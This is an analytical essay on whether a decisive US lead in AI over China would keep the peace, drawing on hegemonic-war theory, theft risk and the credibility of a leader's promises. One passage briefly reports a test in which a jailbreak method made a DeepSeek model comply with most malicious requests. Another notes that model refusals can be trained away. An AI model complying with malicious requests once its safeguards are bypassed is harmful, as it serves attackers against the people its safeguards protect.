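Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces a similar idea to Thucydides. A stable system has a clear hierarchy and an unchallenged leader, or hegemon. It becomes unstable when economic or technological change weakens the hierarchy. States then gather behind two rivals, each side's gain becomes the other's loss, and a minor crisis can start a war over who leads. Gilpin doesn't claim that this explains most wars, which he attributes to distrust and escalation. His account gives a leader good reason to want to stay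 ahead, but he also expects technological change to be one of the causes of a leader's decline.

### Wars with smaller states

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agrees that a sole great power won't fight another great power, since by definition there isn't one, but argues that it will fight smaller states instead. During the Cold War, a country threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. With only one great power, a smaller state has no such protector and can't be sure what the great power intends, so it may build up its own weapons. The great power may then attack to stop the buildup.

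The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq between 1990 and 2011, and was at war in 13 of those 22 years. Monteiro compares this with earlier periods by counting "great power years", so a year with six great powers counts six times. The table also gives the rate per calendar year, calculated from his totals.

| Period | Share of great power years at war | Wars involving a great power | Wars per 100 great power years | Wars per 100 calendar years |
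|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18% | 33 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1946–1989, two | 16% | 3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1990–2011, one | 59% | 4 | 18.2 | 18 |

Monteiro describes the figures in the fourth column as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out in any given year. That is right only for the last period. The nineteenth century had several great powers, and wars involving them began more often than they did after 1990. The comparison with the Cold War still holds after this correction, but it rests on very few wars. Even at the Cold War rate, there would have been about a 7 per cent chance of four or more wars in 22 years.

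Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro's measures were a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". The two long counterinsurgencies there accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. By broader measures, such as a person's chance of dying in organised violence, he thought the period was the most peaceful since modern states emerged. That was a fair reading in 2012, but it would be harder to defend after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though by then fewer people thought the world had only one great power.

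Wohlforth conceded that his original argument was incomplete, because a dominant state keeps other major powers at peace only if it chooses to get involved. A lead therefore deters only the attacks that the leader would fight to stop. Ukraine fits this point well, since Russia was far weaker than the United States but its leaders had good reason to think that the United States would not send troops.

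Studies of longer periods conflict too. In 1986 the political scientist William Thompson found that major powers fought one another less when one state dominated, using data that began in 1494. K. Edward Spiezio reported in 1990 that wars between major powers became rarer as Britain's relative strength grew between 1815 and 1939. But Edward Mansfield found in 1988 that more wars began in periods with a hegemon than in periods without one. These findings may differ partly because the studies counted different wars, since a dominant state could prevent large wars while starting or permitting small ones. There have also been so few dominant states in five centuries that no statistical method can separate the effects of dominance from the peculiarities of Britain and the United States.

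### Proposals for a democratic lead in AI

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it should offer China a deal. According to Amadori and colleagues, who quote the proposal, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

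The same year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested an "entente" of democracies that would use its control of chips to gain a clear advantage, then offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". Within twenty years of 1991, scholars were arguing over whether the American dominance that followed the Cold War was ending.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that if the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese access to foreign data centres and curbs distillation, it may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage in talks on safety and trade. In its alternative scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and the balance of power shifts towards China.

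Amodei has since called for slower progress as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls on chips.

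A lead of this kind would keep the peace in the way Wohlforth described only if it were large and lasting, thieves could not erase it, and rivals did not see it as a threat to their survival.

### Large, lasting and safe from theft

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be far bigger than today's, but it would be a lead only in models, whereas Wohlforth had in mind a state that was ahead in everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how an advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics should stop mattering. Anthropic answers that a government can deploy a new capability within weeks, and that better AI will also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Weeks seems plausible for hacking tools but much too fast for anything that needs new factories or retrained officers. Anthropic also accepts that China could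 make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

The case that the lead would last for several years is stronger, because it rests on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better methods, which turns a lead in chips into a lead in models. But even *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which argues that the United States should deny China as much technology as possible, cites estimates that the West's control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that leaves between a quarter and a half of the advantage after ten years.

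A larger lead also makes theft more rewarding. A stolen copy stays useful for as long as the thief was behind, so a single theft gives a challenger that trails by seven months about seven months' benefit, and one that trails by 18 months about 18. The leader's security also has to hold for as long as the lead is supposed to last. If the risk of a successful theft is 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is only 35 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the leader would have to cut the annual risk to about 1 per cent. Export controls give some protection even when security fails, because the thief still needs chips.

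### How the lead looks from Beijing

Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and objects only to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the Chinese people. The party's leaders, who would decide whether to go to war, may find this less reassuring than the company intends. Amadori and colleagues note that some supporters of a democratic lead would also use it to promote democratic reform, which a one-party government could easily take as a plan to remove it. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference is better in this respect, provided Beijing believes it.

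Chinese officials have objected for years to the idea of AI dominance. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage and warned of damage to the global strategic balance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI through international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg regard this as an attempt to slow the United States down while China cheats and catches up. China has an interest in slowing a leader, but so would any state that was behind, including one that meant to keep its word.

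Chinese researchers have also paid close attention to American progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study finding that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, however, predicted in 2019 that a world led by China and the United States as near-equals would be tense but would avoid a major war, partly because of nuclear weapons.

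Anthropic also claims that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of dogmatism, and the claim about talks does need more evidence. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union refused. The first treaty limiting the two countries' missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial ban on nuclear tests both date from 1963, when the United States was well ahead. In September 2026 the White House announced an AI incident hotline with China, even though the gap between the two countries' models was only a few months.

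### Getting ahead is different from being ahead

The United States became the only great power in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed. It did not have to overtake anyone, and no other state faced a last chance to stop it. The peace that followed is therefore evidence about holding a lead, but not much evidence about how dangerous it is to acquire one. A decisive lead in AI would instead come from the leader's own rapid growth, while a nuclear-armed rival watched and perhaps considered an attack.

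Suppose that the annual risk of war is 0.5 per cent if two states stay level and 0.1 per cent once one is securely ahead, and that getting securely ahead takes three years. The table shows how long the lead would have to last to prevent as much risk as it created. The figures are invented, and the calculation adds annual risks together, which is accurate enough for risks this small.

| Annual risk of war while the leader pulls ahead | Extra risk over the three years | Years of secure lead needed to make up for it |
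|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0 |
| 1% | 1.5 percentage points | About 4 |
| 2% | 4.5 percentage points | About 11 |
| 3% | 7.5 percentage points | About 19 |

If the chip advantage fades within a decade, the last two rows are poor choices for anyone who judges them only by the risk of war. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as a war might still accept them. So the case for a lead depends heavily on whether the leader can gain it without frightening its rival.

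### Why a winner's promises are hard to believe

Patell and Guest study how the United States could do this through what they call restraint. It would try to convince its rivals that it would never threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They call what rivals fear "trampling".

A promise is credible if the state that makes it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. For example, a ruthless state with an ordinary lead might gain 10 by attacking a rival but lose 20 because other countries would stop trading with it and trusting it, so it would keep a promise not to attack. With a decisive strategic advantage, the same state might gain 200 and lose only 5, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. The larger lead both raises the reward for cheating and lowers the penalty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

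Spending money to show goodwill does not solve the problem. A ruthless leader that spends 30 on reassuring gestures still comes out 165 ahead by pretending to be friendly until it can attack. It may even be more willing to pay than an honest leader, because it has more to gain from avoiding a war in the meantime. A deposit that the leader forfeits if it attacks would work better, but in this example it would have to be worth more than 195. It would also have to be held where a dominant state couldn't seize it, and a sum that looks enormous today might look small after a few years of AI-driven growth.

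Even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If each American president had a 90 per cent chance of being the type to keep the promise, the chance that five in a row would keep it would be 59 per cent. A rival might also suspect that so much power would change whoever held it.

The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and that a rival would also want proof that there were no secret models without the restriction. A thief with the weights could test the refusals directly, which most inspectors could not do. But the test would prove little, because anyone with the weights, including the American government, can cheaply train the refusals away.

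Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall risk of being trampled is 6 per cent. If diplomacy and written limits on American models halve the last figure, the risk falls to 3 per cent, which might be enough to prevent an attack. If Beijing were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the same effort would only cut the risk from 50 per cent to 25.

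Rivals are also easier to reassure if they expect to catch up eventually, because the leader's promises then have to hold for only a few years. This is a problem for a leader that wants a permanent advantage, since rivals have to rely more on its promises as it convinces them that the advantage will last.

### The case for keeping AI in balance

Dan Hendrycks and others propose avoiding the problem by preserving a balance of AI capabilities. No state would then have to trust a winner's promises or face a last chance to stop a rival from becoming dominant. Patell and Guest see a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a war.

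Anthropic's main objection is close to Brundage's, that a tight race leads companies to cut corners on safety. Anthropic adds that such a race makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about a race in which neither side feels able to slow down.

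A lead gives the leader time to be careful, but taking that time shortens the lead. If the United States were 24 months ahead and spent 12 of them on safety work while China carried on at full speed, it would be 12 months ahead afterwards. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. His proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait. Companies could keep working with their older models while they waited, so each wait would shorten the lead by less than its full length. Over several generations of models, the waits could still use up much of a lead of a few months.

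Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is far too short to allow this, so Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to buy time and show that it is serious, and resume only if China seems determined to race anyway. If Lifland is right about the time needed, even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be too short.

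Dodge and Hochberg think no such deal could work, because China would cheat and inspectors can't tell what a model is for. They prefer to go as fast as possible. They are probably right that limits on what models can do would be very hard to check. Limits on computing power look more practical, since large data centres are visible from space and few companies can make the chips. Dodge and Hochberg use much the same facts to argue that export controls can hold China back.

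A leak can also bring the two sides' AI capabilities closer to balance. But a secret theft does not give them the shared knowledge of each other's position, or the assurance about the future, that an agreement could.
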